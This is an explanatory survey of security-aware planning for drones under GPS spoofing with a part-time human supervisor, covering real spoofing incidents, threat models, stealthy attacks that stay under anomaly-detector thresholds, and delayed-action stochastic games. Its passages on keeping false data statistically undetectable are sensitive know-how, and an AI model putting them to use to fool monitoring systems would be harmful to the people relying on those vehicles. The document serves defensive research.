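# Planning for autonomous systems under attack with a human supervisor

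## The problem: false inputs, a planner and a part-time supervisor

Autonomous systems are machines, such as drones, driverless cars and ships on autopilot, that choose their own actions based on sensor readings and incoming messages. Most have some human oversight, though rarely at every moment, and most depend on information that an outsider could falsify. Researchers in planning under attack study how such a machine can choose actions that stay safe when part of its information is false, and how a person who checks on it only occasionally can help. A recurring example is a small drone that navigates by satellite while an operator on the ground has a map and the picture from the drone's camera.

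### From measurement to movement

A drone in flight repeats a cycle many times a second. Its sensors measure position, speed, height and heading. An estimator, a program that combines these measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves, produces the believed state, which is the system's estimate of where the drone is. The planner picks actions for a certain number of steps ahead, called the horizon, that lead from the believed state to the goal while avoiding obstacles and forbidden areas. A controller turns the next action into motor commands, and the sensors take new measurements. The true state, where the drone actually is, affects this cycle only through the measurements.

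An attacker can steer a vehicle whose motors and software are working correctly by falsifying the reports its controller receives. Suppose a drone's reported height is its true height *h* plus an error *e*, and the controller is set to hold a height *r*. It adjusts the motors until *h* + *e* = *r*, which puts the drone at *r* − *e*. If the controller is set to hold 50 feet and the reported height is 30 feet too high, the drone settles at 20 feet. A more precise controller would only keep the drone closer to that wrong height.

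A team from the University of Texas at Austin produced this effect on a real aircraft on 19 June 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The team used spoofing, which means feeding a sensor counterfeit signals that it accepts as real. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long, of a type used by police and in the condition sold by the manufacturer. The drone hovered on its own some 50 or 60 feet up (the team's accounts differ), and the transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 metres away. The counterfeit satellite signals indicated that the drone was drifting upward, and its flight controller responded with a dive. Todd Humphreys, who led the team, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives a month later that a safety pilot took manual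 control at about 10 feet. He also showed the committee an animation in which a "ghost" drone, marking the estimated position, slides away from the real one. The ghost, rather than the real drone, lines up with the destination.

False vertical speed from the satellite receiver was enough to bring down the Hornet Mini despite its other sensors. The drone took direct height readings only from its altimeter, which the attack did not affect, but its estimator still used the receiver's vertical speed to predict where the drone would be next. The receiver also ran a standard integrity check, which discards any satellite signal that disagrees with the rest. The check found no outlier because the counterfeit signals all agreed with one another.

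The University of Texas at Austin's announcement, *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that a spoofer can commandeer a drone. The result was narrower than the headlines suggested, because the drone was hovering at low altitude and the team controlled it only briefly. Shepard and colleagues point out that causing a crash is much easier than steering a drone precisely, which requires the attacker to know the drone's true position to within metres and to model its control system. In a statement to the same House hearing, the industry association AUVSI similarly objected that spoofing was feasible in a controlled experiment against an aircraft with few safeguards, but much harder in the field.

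### The RQ-170 case

Papers in this field often cite a more famous incident whose cause is far less certain. In December 2011 Iranian state television showed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a US stealth surveillance drone. The claim that it was spoofed comes from one unnamed Iranian engineer, whose account appeared that month in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then falsified its position so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan.

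American officials denied this from the start. One of them, speaking anonymously in a report carried by the News Tribune, said the drone had malfunctioned and that the Iranians "had nothing to do with it". Steve Ragan reported for SecurityWeek that General Norton Schwartz, then Air Force chief of staff, later told Reuters that Iran was not responsible and that the Air Force knew the cause but would not release it. Outside specialists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* doubted that Iran could find a stealth aircraft, let alone imitate the military's encrypted satellite signals, and most thought a mechanical or other failure was more likely. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011), however, noted that officials who saw no evidence of hacking had not made clear how they would know.

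The aircraft's loss and its capture in fairly good condition are established, but the cause is not. A single anonymous source with an obvious interest attributes the loss to spoofing, and the grounds for denying this are secret. CPS-VO's *CAREER*, the public summary of a US research award, cites the capture as having shown that attackers can compromise even safety-critical military systems. The record does not support so strong a claim, and the Texas test is a better basis for the concern.

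### How common interference has become

Airliners provide better evidence that the threat is current. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, distinguishes jamming, which drowns out satellite signals, from spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working. Spoofing is harder to notice and, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), more dangerous, because the cockpit displays a false position, sometimes with no warning. The same document names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation.

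Reported jamming events rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reported spoofing incidents by 193%, according to IATA (2026). Those figures count incident reports, and reporting habits can change along with the thing reported. A second series avoids that problem, because it uses data that aircraft record automatically:

| Year | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
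| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then nearly levelled off. Late in 2026, IATA's head of operations and safety, Nick Careen, put the rise in signal-loss events since 2023 at 60% in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*. But a lost signal is different from a false one, and when IATA published its assessment in February 2026, it was still developing a way to identify spoofing in the recorded data. The evidence that spoofing nearly tripled therefore comes only from reports. Airline figures also don't apply directly to small drones, which fly in different places and usually carry worse backup sensors.

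### Detectors and stealthy attacks

The usual technical defence is an anomaly detector, a program that predicts the next measurement from a model of the vehicle and raises an alarm when the actual measurement differs too much. A sudden jump of a kilometre will trip almost any detector. But the tolerance must be above zero, because wind, sensor noise and flaws in the model constantly produce small differences, and a detector that raised an alarm for each one would be useless.

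A stealthy attack stays inside that tolerance. Suppose a detector accepts differences of up to two metres per step. If an attacker shifts the reported position by one metre at each step, and the estimator fully incorporates each shift before the next, the believed position can end up 100 metres from the true one after 100 steps without an alarm. (Control theorists define stealthiness formally in terms of the detector's alarm rate.) Staying under the tolerance limits how fast the attacker can move the believed position. According to *Drones in Distress* (2019), a covert attacker may have to limit the changes it imposes, while an overt one can impose any position but risks detection.

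A detector is therefore useful even against attacks it never catches, because it limits how fast they can work. Better inertial sensors, which measure motion without any outside signal, tighten the limit. Humphreys estimated in the written testimony that an attacker might be able to induce only a fifth as much false acceleration unnoticed in a larger aircraft with good inertial sensors as in a small drone. This holds only if the navigation system compares the inertial readings with the outside signal.

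### The supervisor, the map and the camera

Small errors still add up over a long flight, and something has to reset them. The person in charge could do this. With a human *in* the loop, the system proposes each action and waits for approval. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself, but a supervisor can intervene. Duke University's *Human-On-Loop Research* describes the second arrangement as one in which a person supervises one or more autonomous systems, whose autonomy leaves that person free to attend to them intermittently, along with other tasks. One operator can therefore run several drones, but at any given moment the operator may not be looking at the one under attack.

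The operator can check the drone's reported position against its camera picture, which false satellite signals do not alter. The map on the operator's screen shows the drone at its reported position, and the camera shows the ground beneath its true position. If the map shows a river junction where the camera shows a car park, something is wrong. This comparison is the location check, which the original papers call a geolocation task. IATA similarly recommends that airline crews cross-check their position against radio beacons, inertial navigation and visual references. The location check takes time and attention, and it can fail, for example over featureless terrain, where the picture may fit many places on the map equally well.

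*Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) reduces the situation to a drone on a grid. The drone starts in zone A, and its planner sends it north, toward zone C. An attacker who wants to stay stealthy can bend the move only slightly, so the drone goes north-west, north or north-east. The planner's estimated position is now C, but the drone could be in B, C or D, and the planner cannot determine which. These possible positions form the reachable set. On an open grid, the set widens with every unchecked step, spanning three columns after one move north, five after two and seven after three. A successful location check shrinks it to a single zone. The planner therefore has two connected tasks. It must choose a route that is safe for every position in the set, and it must decide when the set has grown wide enough to justify interrupting the operator.

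### Chance and adversaries

The standard model for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in each, and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. If the aim is to reach a goal safely, let *V*(*s*) be the highest achievable probability of doing so from state *s*, with *V* = 1 at the goal and *V* = 0 in a forbidden zone. Everywhere else, *V*(*s*) is the maximum, over the available actions *a*, of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′), the average of *V* over the possible next states *s*′, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a short route passes a forbidden zone and wind pushes the drone into it one time in ten, while a detour succeeds with probability 0.85. The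 planner takes the short route because it succeeds with probability 0.9.

Wind pushes the drone sideways by chance, but an attacker who can cause the same push at will can cause it every time, which drops the short route's score from 0.9 to 0. A stochastic game models this by adding a second player. In the turn-based version that Elfar and colleagues use, each state belongs to the drone, to the attacker or to chance. The calculation takes the largest value at the drone's states, the smallest at the attacker's and the average at chance states. If the attacker cannot push the drone from the detour into a forbidden zone, the detour keeps its score of 0.85 and becomes the better choice. In its simplest form, security-aware planning gives up a little performance when there is no attack in exchange for a guarantee that holds against any attack the model allows. The guarantee covers nothing outside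 the model, so its usefulness depends heavily on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Standard stochastic games assume that every player sees the current state. A drone under a stealthy attack does not have access to its true position, and a planner that cannot tell zone C from zone D cannot use a policy that calls for different actions in each. To solve this problem, Elfar and colleagues rearranged the order of moves so that existing software could handle the game.

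### Where the research came from

Human supervisory control and control security developed as separate fields. Human supervisory control is the study of people who oversee automation, such as pilots using an autopilot or operators in a power station. Its researchers measured workload, attention and confusion about what the automation was doing, and they usually assumed that the displays were accurate. One of their tools was RESCHU, a simulator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* says it tests supervisory tasks such as surveillance and identification. Control security came from engineering. Its researchers worked out which false measurements a detector will miss and how to build estimators and controllers that tolerate them, but their equations seldom included the operator.

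In March 2017 Miroslav Pajic, an engineer at Duke University, began a project to join the two under a National Science Foundation award that ran until February 2024. According to CPS-VO's summary, the plan was to combine attack-resilient control with the human ability to reason inductively and supply context during an attack. Mary Cummings, a supervisory-control researcher who had earlier worked at MIT, co-wrote several of the resulting papers. The project's page at Duke describes a single operator commanding several drones whose satellite receivers are open to attack. The method it gives is to study how operators behave, turn that behaviour into formal models, and then compute the best division of work between operator and machine.

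For the first of these tasks, the group needed a testbed for observing how people deal with attacks. Duke University names the scarcity of such testbeds as a main obstacle to progress. The group extended RESCHU into RESCHU-SA, which generates maps with regions that are rich or poor in landmarks and simulates the video a drone would send from any point on them. In normal mode, the video matches the drone's position on the map. In attack mode, the map shows the falsified position and the video shows the true one. The experimenter sets whether the attack is aggressive or stealthy, when it begins, and what warnings the drone raises. The group could then measure how often operators notice the discrepancy, which any plan that relies on a human check has to take into account.

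## Writing the threat model

A planner can guard against an attack only if its model includes that attack as a set of possible moves. A warning that the satellite position may be false is useful to an operator, but a planner needs a rule that lists, for every action the drone might take, all the results an attacker could cause. Elfar and colleagues, for example, give a move north three possible results. To justify such a rule, the writer of the threat model has to find out which parts of the system the attacker can reach, what the attacker knows, and how large an error the attacker can introduce without triggering the anomaly detector. The threat model should also list everything the attacker is assumed unable to touch, because the planner's guarantee depends on those assumptions.

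### Entry points, layer by layer

*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) divides a robot's software into perception, planning and control, each of which works on the output of the one before. An error in perception, where the software interprets sensor data, can therefore reach the motors. The threat model for a supervised drone needs a longer list of entry points, because an attacker could also get in through the command link or the operator's screen. The table covers seven entry points, on the assumption that the attacker wants to go unnoticed.

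| Entry point | Attacker needs to know | Attacker reads | Attacker alters | Must stay intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Roughly how the receiver behaves | The drone's position and speed | The signal reaching the receiver | Agreement with the other sensors |
| Perception | How the software recognises things | The scene | What a sensor picks up, such as a road sign | A scene that looks normal to people |
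| State estimate | How the estimator weighs its inputs | Sensor data | The numbers the estimator receives | Small differences from the prediction |
| Map or goal | How the planner searches | The planned route | Obstacles, permitted moves or the destination | A believable route |
| Command link | The message format | Messages in transit | Instructions to the drone | The normal flow of messages |
| Actuators | How the vehicle responds | Motor commands | Motor commands | The expected measurements |
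| Operator's display | What the operator expects to see | The map and camera picture | The map, picture or warnings | Agreement between map and picture |

Two of these rows have well-known examples in cars. In 2020, as Neupane and colleagues recount, researchers subtly altered a speed limit sign and made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. The camera worked, but the software misread the sign. In 2015, hackers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The car did not verify the origin of new code, so the hackers could reprogram a chip that sends instructions to the steering and brakes. For drones, *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* (2024) ranks attacks on satellite positioning among the most severe threats. It also attributes many problems to unencrypted data and unsecured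 transmission, so the command link belongs on the list too.

The damage often appears in a different layer from the one the attacker entered. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of sensor spoofing against cars, drones and automated guided vehicles, traces seven paths from false sensor data to a vehicle's actions. False motion data can destabilise a drone's controller directly and bring the drone down. A false position inside a no-fly zone can make the planner land the drone, and a false position that shifts slowly can lead a vehicle to the wrong destination. An attacker can also change a vehicle's goal through its microphone, much as hidden text can redirect an agent that plans with a language model.

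Two of the seven paths go around the control loop twice. In one, false motion data make the camera compensate for movement that never happened, which blurs the picture and causes the recognition software to misidentify an object. Someone who only marked the motion sensor as vulnerable and the camera as safe would miss this attack. Each entry point therefore needs a second check for supposedly safe parts that depend on it.

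### Knowledge, disclosure and disruption

Attackers who use the same entry point can have very different capabilities. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker by three quantities. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the physical system, its controller and its anomaly detector. Disclosure is the set of sensor and command channels the attacker can read during the attack. Disruption is the set of channels the attacker can alter, plus any physical means of disturbing the system.

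In their notation the attack at step *k* is *a*ₖ = *g*(*K*, *I*ₖ), where *K* stands for the advance knowledge, *I*ₖ for the data gathered so far, and *g* for the attacker's policy. Disruption determines where *a*ₖ enters the system. The scheme places familiar attacks as follows:

| Attack | Model knowledge | Reads | Alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Some channels | Nothing |
| Denial of service | None | Nothing | Whether data arrive |
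| Replay | None for the false data | The channels it will falsify | The same channels |
| Bias injection | Limited | Nothing | Some channels, by a constant error |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact model of the physical system | Nothing | Actuator commands |
| Covert | Complete | All channels | All channels |

In a replay attack, the attacker records normal measurements and plays them back while something else happens to the machinery. Teixeira and colleagues classify one operating mode of Stuxnet, malware reported to have disrupted an industrial control system, as a replay attack. In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker sends commands whose effects cancel out in the measurements, which requires an exact model of the system. In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and alters the measurements to hide the consequences. Keeping a drone's design secret would hinder a zero-dynamics attack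 but would do little against a replay attack, because an attacker can record and replay normal data without understanding the system.

The threat model also has to specify the attacker's goal. Teixeira and colleagues define a safe set of states and count an attack as successful if it drives the true state out of that set without setting off the alarm. For the drone, the safe set is every position outside the forbidden zones. Their definition covers physical damage but leaves out attackers who only want to waste the drone's battery or the operator's time. A designer who wants the planner to account for those goals has to add them separately.

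The scheme is still in use. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that later researchers have usually assumed a worst case in which the attacker has complete knowledge of the system, including the alarm threshold. They have also usually let the attacker alter either sensors or actuators, but not both. This second assumption is lenient, since an attacker with complete knowledge and access to both can mount a covert attack that is provably undetectable. The paper suggests using the number of components an attacker must compromise as a stand-in for likelihood, on the grounds that attacks needing fewer components are more feasible. By that measure, satellite spoofing ranks high in likelihood because the attacker needs to compromise only one receiver.

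### Two definitions of stealth

Control engineers usually call an attack stealthy if it never triggers an alarm based on the residual *r*, the measurement minus the prediction. The detector raises the alarm when the score *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r* exceeds a threshold τ. Σ is the residual's covariance matrix, which records how much each component normally varies and how the components vary together. Weighting by Σ⁻¹ makes a residual count for more when it normally varies less. In one dimension, the score is the squared residual divided by its variance, so a two-metre residual scores 4 if the standard deviation is one metre and 0.25 if it is four metres.

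Raising τ reduces false alarms but lets an attacker introduce larger errors without detection. For a horizontal position with normally distributed errors, the chance that a genuine reading exceeds τ is *e*^(−τ/2). Setting τ to 9.2 gives a false alarm on 1% of readings. At five readings a second, that is about one every 20 seconds, which no operator would tolerate for long. Raising τ to 13.8 cuts false alarms to one in a thousand readings, or about one every three minutes. If the standard deviation is one metre in each direction, this also increases the largest residual that passes the test from about 3.0 metres to 3.7.

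This definition is weak because it refers to one particular test, and Anand and colleagues list six in common use. One of them, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, adds up residuals over time after subtracting a small allowance, so a steady error too small to trigger an alarm on any one reading can still accumulate until it does. An attack that is stealthy against the covariance-weighted test may therefore be detected by CUSUM, and a defender who reads that an attack was undetected needs to know which test was used.

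*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024) defines stealth against every possible detector. A detector can raise an alarm during an attack (a true detection) or during normal flight (a false alarm). A program that ignores the data and raises alarms at random is equally likely to raise one in either case. An attack is *strictly stealthy* if no detector can do better than this at any time, and *ε-stealthy* if no detector's chance of a true detection exceeds its chance of a false alarm by more than ε. For example, if ε is 0.05, a detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm has at most a 6% chance of detecting the attack.

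One can prove that an attack meets this standard by comparing the probability distribution *Q* of the data under attack with the distribution *P* of normal data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) d*x*, where *q* and *p* are the densities of *Q* and *P*, is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The attack is ε-stealthy if the divergence is at most log(1/(1 − ε²)). For ε = 0.05 that limit is only about 0.0025, so the attacked data must be statistically almost the same as data from a normal flight. A more sophisticated test on the same data would then help the defender very little.

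### Falsifying only the satellite position

Khazraei and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls a single sensor can meet this strict standard against a quadcopter with a satellite receiver and inertial sensors. If the drone's closed control loop is *incrementally exponentially stable*, an attacker who falsifies only the satellite position can push the drone as far off course as desired while remaining ε-stealthy. The attacker needs no model of the drone, its estimator or its controller, and the theorem holds for a broad class of estimators and controllers.

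Earlier work assumed a more capable attacker. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) showed that an attacker with complete knowledge can do serious undetected harm through a system's sensors if the closed loop is incrementally stable and the system without its controller is unstable. If the attacker knows less, extra conditions must hold, and the attack's stealth depends on how accurate the attacker's knowledge is. The 2024 theorem removes the need for a model in the case of satellite position.

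The stability condition concerns two copies of the same control loop that start in different states but receive the same targets, wind and sensor noise. The loop is incrementally exponentially stable if the difference between the copies always shrinks at least exponentially, so that an initial difference of size *D* is at most κ*D*λ^(−*t*) after *t* steps, for some constants κ and λ greater than 1. With κ = 2 and λ = 1.1, an initial difference of 10 units falls below 0.2 units within 50 steps.

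Engineers want a drone's control loop to be stable so that the drone recovers from disturbances such as gusts. This stability also helps to hide an attack. A well-chosen attack disturbs the loop slightly when it starts, and the loop then settles. The traces in the sensor data fade while the drone's true path continues to diverge from the planned one.

A defender needs evidence about position from outside the two sensors the anomaly detector uses. Replacing the detector would not help much, because the theorem covers all detectors that work from those sensors. Making the controller less stable would also be a poor defence, since a quadcopter cannot stay in the air without good stabilisation. The operator's location check is one source of independent evidence. *Drones in Distress* proposes another, in which a drone works out its position from nearby drones instead of its own receiver, although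 this only helps if the nearby drones' own position estimates are correct. How often to consult such a source depends on how quickly an attack can push the drone off course. Khazraei and colleagues found that a stealthier attack takes longer to produce a given deviation, so regular independent checks limit how far the drone can stray between them.

The experimental support for the theorem is a simulation in which a drone flew around a square with 100-metre sides and ended 10 metres from its intended endpoint. Over 5,000 runs, a covariance-weighted test and a CUSUM test, both set to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, raised alarms about as often under attack as in normal flight. The proof leaves out air resistance that depends on speed, although the simulation included some drag. It also assumes the attacker can add an exact error to the receiver's reading, which real transmitting hardware may not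 be able to do. The theorem does not cover drones with a downward-looking camera or another independent position sensor, or drones whose loop fails the stability condition. Drones that fail the condition may still be vulnerable, because the theorem does not show that the condition is required for an attack to succeed.

### From stealth to a reachable set

A planner on a grid works with the reachable set because it cannot use probability densities directly. Elfar and colleagues let the attacker shift each move by at most one compass direction and leave larger deviations to the anomaly detector. If the set before a move is Ω, the set after it contains every cell that can be reached from a cell in Ω under a permitted deviation.

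For the drone flying north from column 0, each step adds a sideways shift of −1, 0 or 1 column. After *h* steps the total shift can be any whole number from −*h* to *h*, so the drone may be in any of 2*h* + 1 columns. After four steps that makes nine:

| Steps since the last successful check | Possible columns | Number of columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 5 |
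| 3 | −3 to 3 | 7 |
| 4 | −4 to 4 | 9 |

The attacker has 3⁴ = 81 sequences of shifts over four steps. Nineteen of them end in the middle column and one ends in the column farthest east. Random gusts, equally likely in each direction, would carry the drone to the eastern edge about once in 81 flights, but an attacker can choose that sequence every time. If the eastern edge is a forbidden zone, the straight route north is unsafe at four steps.

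The result depends on which moves the attacker is allowed. If the attacker could also hold the drone back, so that at each step it might fail to advance a row, the set after four steps would cover nine columns and five rows, or 45 cells. The rule of one column per step may overstate what the attacker can do, since on square cells it lets the drone drift sideways as fast as it flies forward. Suppose the cells are 50 metres wide, the drone crosses one every 10 seconds, and the detector limits hidden drift to one metre per second. After four steps the drone is at most 40 metres off course. If it started in the middle of its column, it can be in only three columns instead of nine. A planner that used the nine-column set would still be safe, but it would take unnecessary detours and interrupt the operator more often than necessary. The shift per step should therefore be based on a measured limit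 on hidden drift rather than chosen to suit the grid.

### Trust in the camera, the map and the people

A location check can shrink the reachable set only if the attacker has not also falsified the evidence the check uses. A companion study from Duke, *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), assumes that the camera feed can be trusted. It also assumes that the attacker knows the drone's true position, which is cautious, and that no attacks occur during at least the first horizon, because otherwise the drone might never reach its target. The assumptions about the camera and the attack-free period favour the defender, and the planner's guarantee holds only if both are true.

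An operator who trusts the camera is also trusting the lens, the scene, the link that carries the video, and the screen that shows it next to the map. Xu and colleagues list the camera as one of six common sensors that attackers can spoof. Most of the camera attacks in their review use stickers or projected light to mislead software that recognises objects and lanes. These would probably not fool an operator comparing a whole road layout with a map. The danger is greater if software makes the comparison, because Xu and colleagues also designed an attack that alters a vehicle's computed location through its camera or laser scanner. They tested prototypes of their new methods on a driving dataset.

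Their review is best known for counting 103 ways to attack a vehicle by spoofing its sensors. Earlier researchers had demonstrated 26 of these and never considered the other 77. Xu and colleagues derived the total from a model of how data flow through a vehicle. They judged that most of the 77 would be easy to carry out with existing techniques, but that judgement is weaker evidence than a demonstration. The total excludes jamming and attacks on software, onboard networks and communication protocols. It therefore omits attacks that replace the drone's video in transit, which could defeat the location check completely by making the picture agree with the false map.

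The planner also relies on its map. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who removes actions from the planner's list of options, as a false obstacle on a drone's map would, without changing the agent's position. It considered five levels of attacker. Some knew only the agent's position and destination, while others knew the rule of thumb that guided the planner's search or could see the agent's next move. In mazes of 15 by 15 cells, removing a single action left D* Lite, a widely used route planner, with a worse route or none in 66.9% of randomly chosen problems. Removing two raised this to 82.7%. On some types of problem from an international planning competition, removing three actions out of more than 500 made 70% of the problems unsolvable.

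A maze has few detours, so a drone over open ground would probably be affected less. Vie and colleagues also measured cost and failure to arrive, rather than collisions. Their results still expose a gap in the drone's threat model, because the Duke planner assumes the forbidden zones are known in advance. If an attacker can delete a zone from the map, the planner may send the drone through it even when the drone's position is correct. If the attacker can add false zones, the planner may find no route.

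The person who performs the check might also be compromised. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulates a surveillance team made up of ground vehicles, an AI agent that classifies images and a human analyst. An attacker could compromise any of them, so the system tests them with bait tasks, which look like ordinary work but have answers that only the command centre knows. For example, the analyst occasionally receives an image that someone has already verified. The system treats a wrong answer as a sign of compromise.

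Wan and colleagues assumed that an attack succeeds 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against the AI agent and 5% against the analyst. They gave reasons for this order but no measurements, so the low number of compromised analysts in their results partly reflects the 5% they assumed. The paper is also inconsistent about mission success under heavy attack, which it gives as about 80%, 70% and 60% in different places, compared with less than 10% for a team with no defences. The case for doubting every team member is sounder than any of these numbers. Wan and colleagues still had to trust something, and they chose the command centre, which runs on protected hardware and holds the answers to the bait tasks.

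## Computing a plan when the true position is hidden

Once the threat model lists the attacker's possible moves, the planner needs a strategy that works against all of them. For the drone, that means a route and a schedule of location checks. Elfar and colleagues compute the two together with existing software for stochastic games, after rewriting the game so that the drone's strategy uses only information the drone has. *Modeling and Design of Assured and Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Elfar, 2022) presents the method more generally, as a way to model physical systems whose controllers cannot see part of the state.

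### Why an ordinary solver gives the wrong plan

The software, PRISM-games, is a probabilistic model checker. It calculates how likely a model that includes chance events is to meet a precisely stated requirement. Researchers began work on such methods in the 1980s to verify randomised algorithms. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a more recent shift from checking finished designs to computing controllers that meet a requirement from the start. One of its examples is a planner for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. In a real-world trial, the planner's policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones.

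For a stochastic game, the model checker computes a strategy for one side that works whatever the other side does. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) defines a strategy as a rule for choosing each action based on the game's execution so far. That history includes the attacker's moves, which a drone under stealthy attack cannot see.

Suppose, for example, that the drone has to fly north along column 0 of a grid, with forbidden zones three columns to the east and three to the west. As before, the attacker can turn each move by one compass direction. A drone that knew its true column could stay safe indefinitely. At column 2, just inside the eastern edge, it would fly north-west. At worst, the attacker could turn that move north, leaving the drone in column 2. An ordinary solver would therefore calculate that the drone gets through with probability 1 and never needs a check.

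The real drone does not know that it is in column 2. If it keeps flying north, the attacker can turn its first three moves to the north-east and put it in the forbidden zone at step three. On this route, the guarantee without a check is 0. In their companion study on human–drone protocols, Elfar and colleagues call the ordinary solver's strategy useless because it depends on specific attacker moves that the drone cannot know.

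### The hidden-information game

A *hidden-information game* separates what is true from what the drone knows. Each state has four parts: the true position *t*, the believed position *u*, the reachable set Ω, and whose turn it is (the drone's, the attacker's or chance's). The attacker knows all four, while the drone knows all except *t*. At the start, *t* and *u* are equal, and Ω contains only that position.

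When the drone makes a move *a*, the believed position shifts as intended and Ω widens. The attacker then picks a move *b* from β(*a*), the list of permitted distortions of *a*, and the true position shifts by *b*. Instead of moving, the drone can request a location check, written θ. With probability *p*(*t*, *u*), the check succeeds, which sets *u* to *t* and shrinks Ω to that single position; otherwise nothing changes.

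Here is one possible play in the corridor:

| Event | True column | Believed column | Possible columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone chooses north | 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Attacker turns the move north-east | 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Drone chooses north | 1 | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| Attacker turns the move north-east | 2 | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| Check succeeds | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In a check, the operator compares the ground at the drone's true position with the map at its reported position, so the chance of success depends on both. Because the true position is hidden, the drone cannot calculate that chance at the moment it has to decide.

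Games with a partly hidden state are much harder to solve than games in which everyone sees the whole state. In *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) ask whether a player can reach a target with a probability of at least one half. An algorithm can always answer this question if everyone sees the whole state. If the state is partly hidden, the question is undecidable even with only one player, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every game. They also explain that it makes sense to assume an attacker who sees everything, because a strategy that wins against a fully informed opponent also wins against a less informed one.

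Limiting the number of steps makes the problem solvable in principle, but it can still be very large. The classical approach replaces the hidden position with the reachable set, which the drone knows. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* that there can be exponentially more sets than positions. A grid of 64 cells has 2⁶⁴ − 1 non-empty sets, or about 18 quintillion, although a particular flight would encounter only a small fraction of them. The set may also contain too little information. Chatterjee and Doyen proved that a player who never acts at random sometimes needs to know more about the past than which states are still possible.

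Another approach works with probabilities over the possible states. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes algorithms that approximate a game's value with lower and upper bounds. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) notes that existing algorithms for games where one player cannot see the full state adapt methods designed for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. These algorithms need specialised solvers. In *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, Khakpour and Parker (2022) wrote that they knew of no practical tool for stochastic games of this kind. Elfar and colleagues changed the game so that they could use a mature existing tool.

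### Postponing the attacker's moves

Between two successful checks, the drone learns nothing about its true position. From its point of view, it makes no difference when the attacker's moves take place, so long as they have all taken place by the time the operator looks at the camera picture. A *delayed-action game* uses this freedom to change the order of play. If the drone's moves are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and the attacker's are *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the order

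*a*₁ *b*₁ *a*₂ *b*₂ … *a*ₙ *b*ₙ θ

becomes

*a*₁ *a*₂ … *a*ₙ θ *b*₁ *b*₂ … *b*ₙ.

When the drone chooses *a*₂ in the new game, the attacker has not yet chosen *b*₁. The solver cannot base the drone's decision on a move that has not happened, so it can treat the game as one in which everyone sees everything.

The state now consists of the last confirmed position, the believed position, a list *w* of the drone's moves since the last confirmation, a counter, and a marker for whose turn it is. Each move updates the believed position and is added to *w*. When the drone requests a check, the attacker goes through *w* in order and chooses a permitted distortion for each move. These choices determine the true position, starting from the last confirmed one. The model then contains both positions, and *p*(*t*, *u*) determines the probability that the check succeeds.

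After a successful check, the model sets the believed position to the true one, clears the list, and restarts play from there. After a failed check, the model discards the attacker's moves and returns to the last confirmed position, but keeps the list. The drone can then fly on or request another check. If it requests one, the attacker responds to the whole list afresh. If the model kept the attacker's moves after a failed check, the solver would have access to the true position and could use it to steer the drone. Discarding them gives the attacker a small advantage, because a real attacker cannot take back a push it has already made.

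Elfar and colleagues proved that the reordering preserves the probability of ending at a given position. This holds for any stretch of play in the hidden-information game that begins and ends with a known position, provided the players make the same moves in the delayed order. Every hidden-information game as they define it has a delayed-action game with this property.

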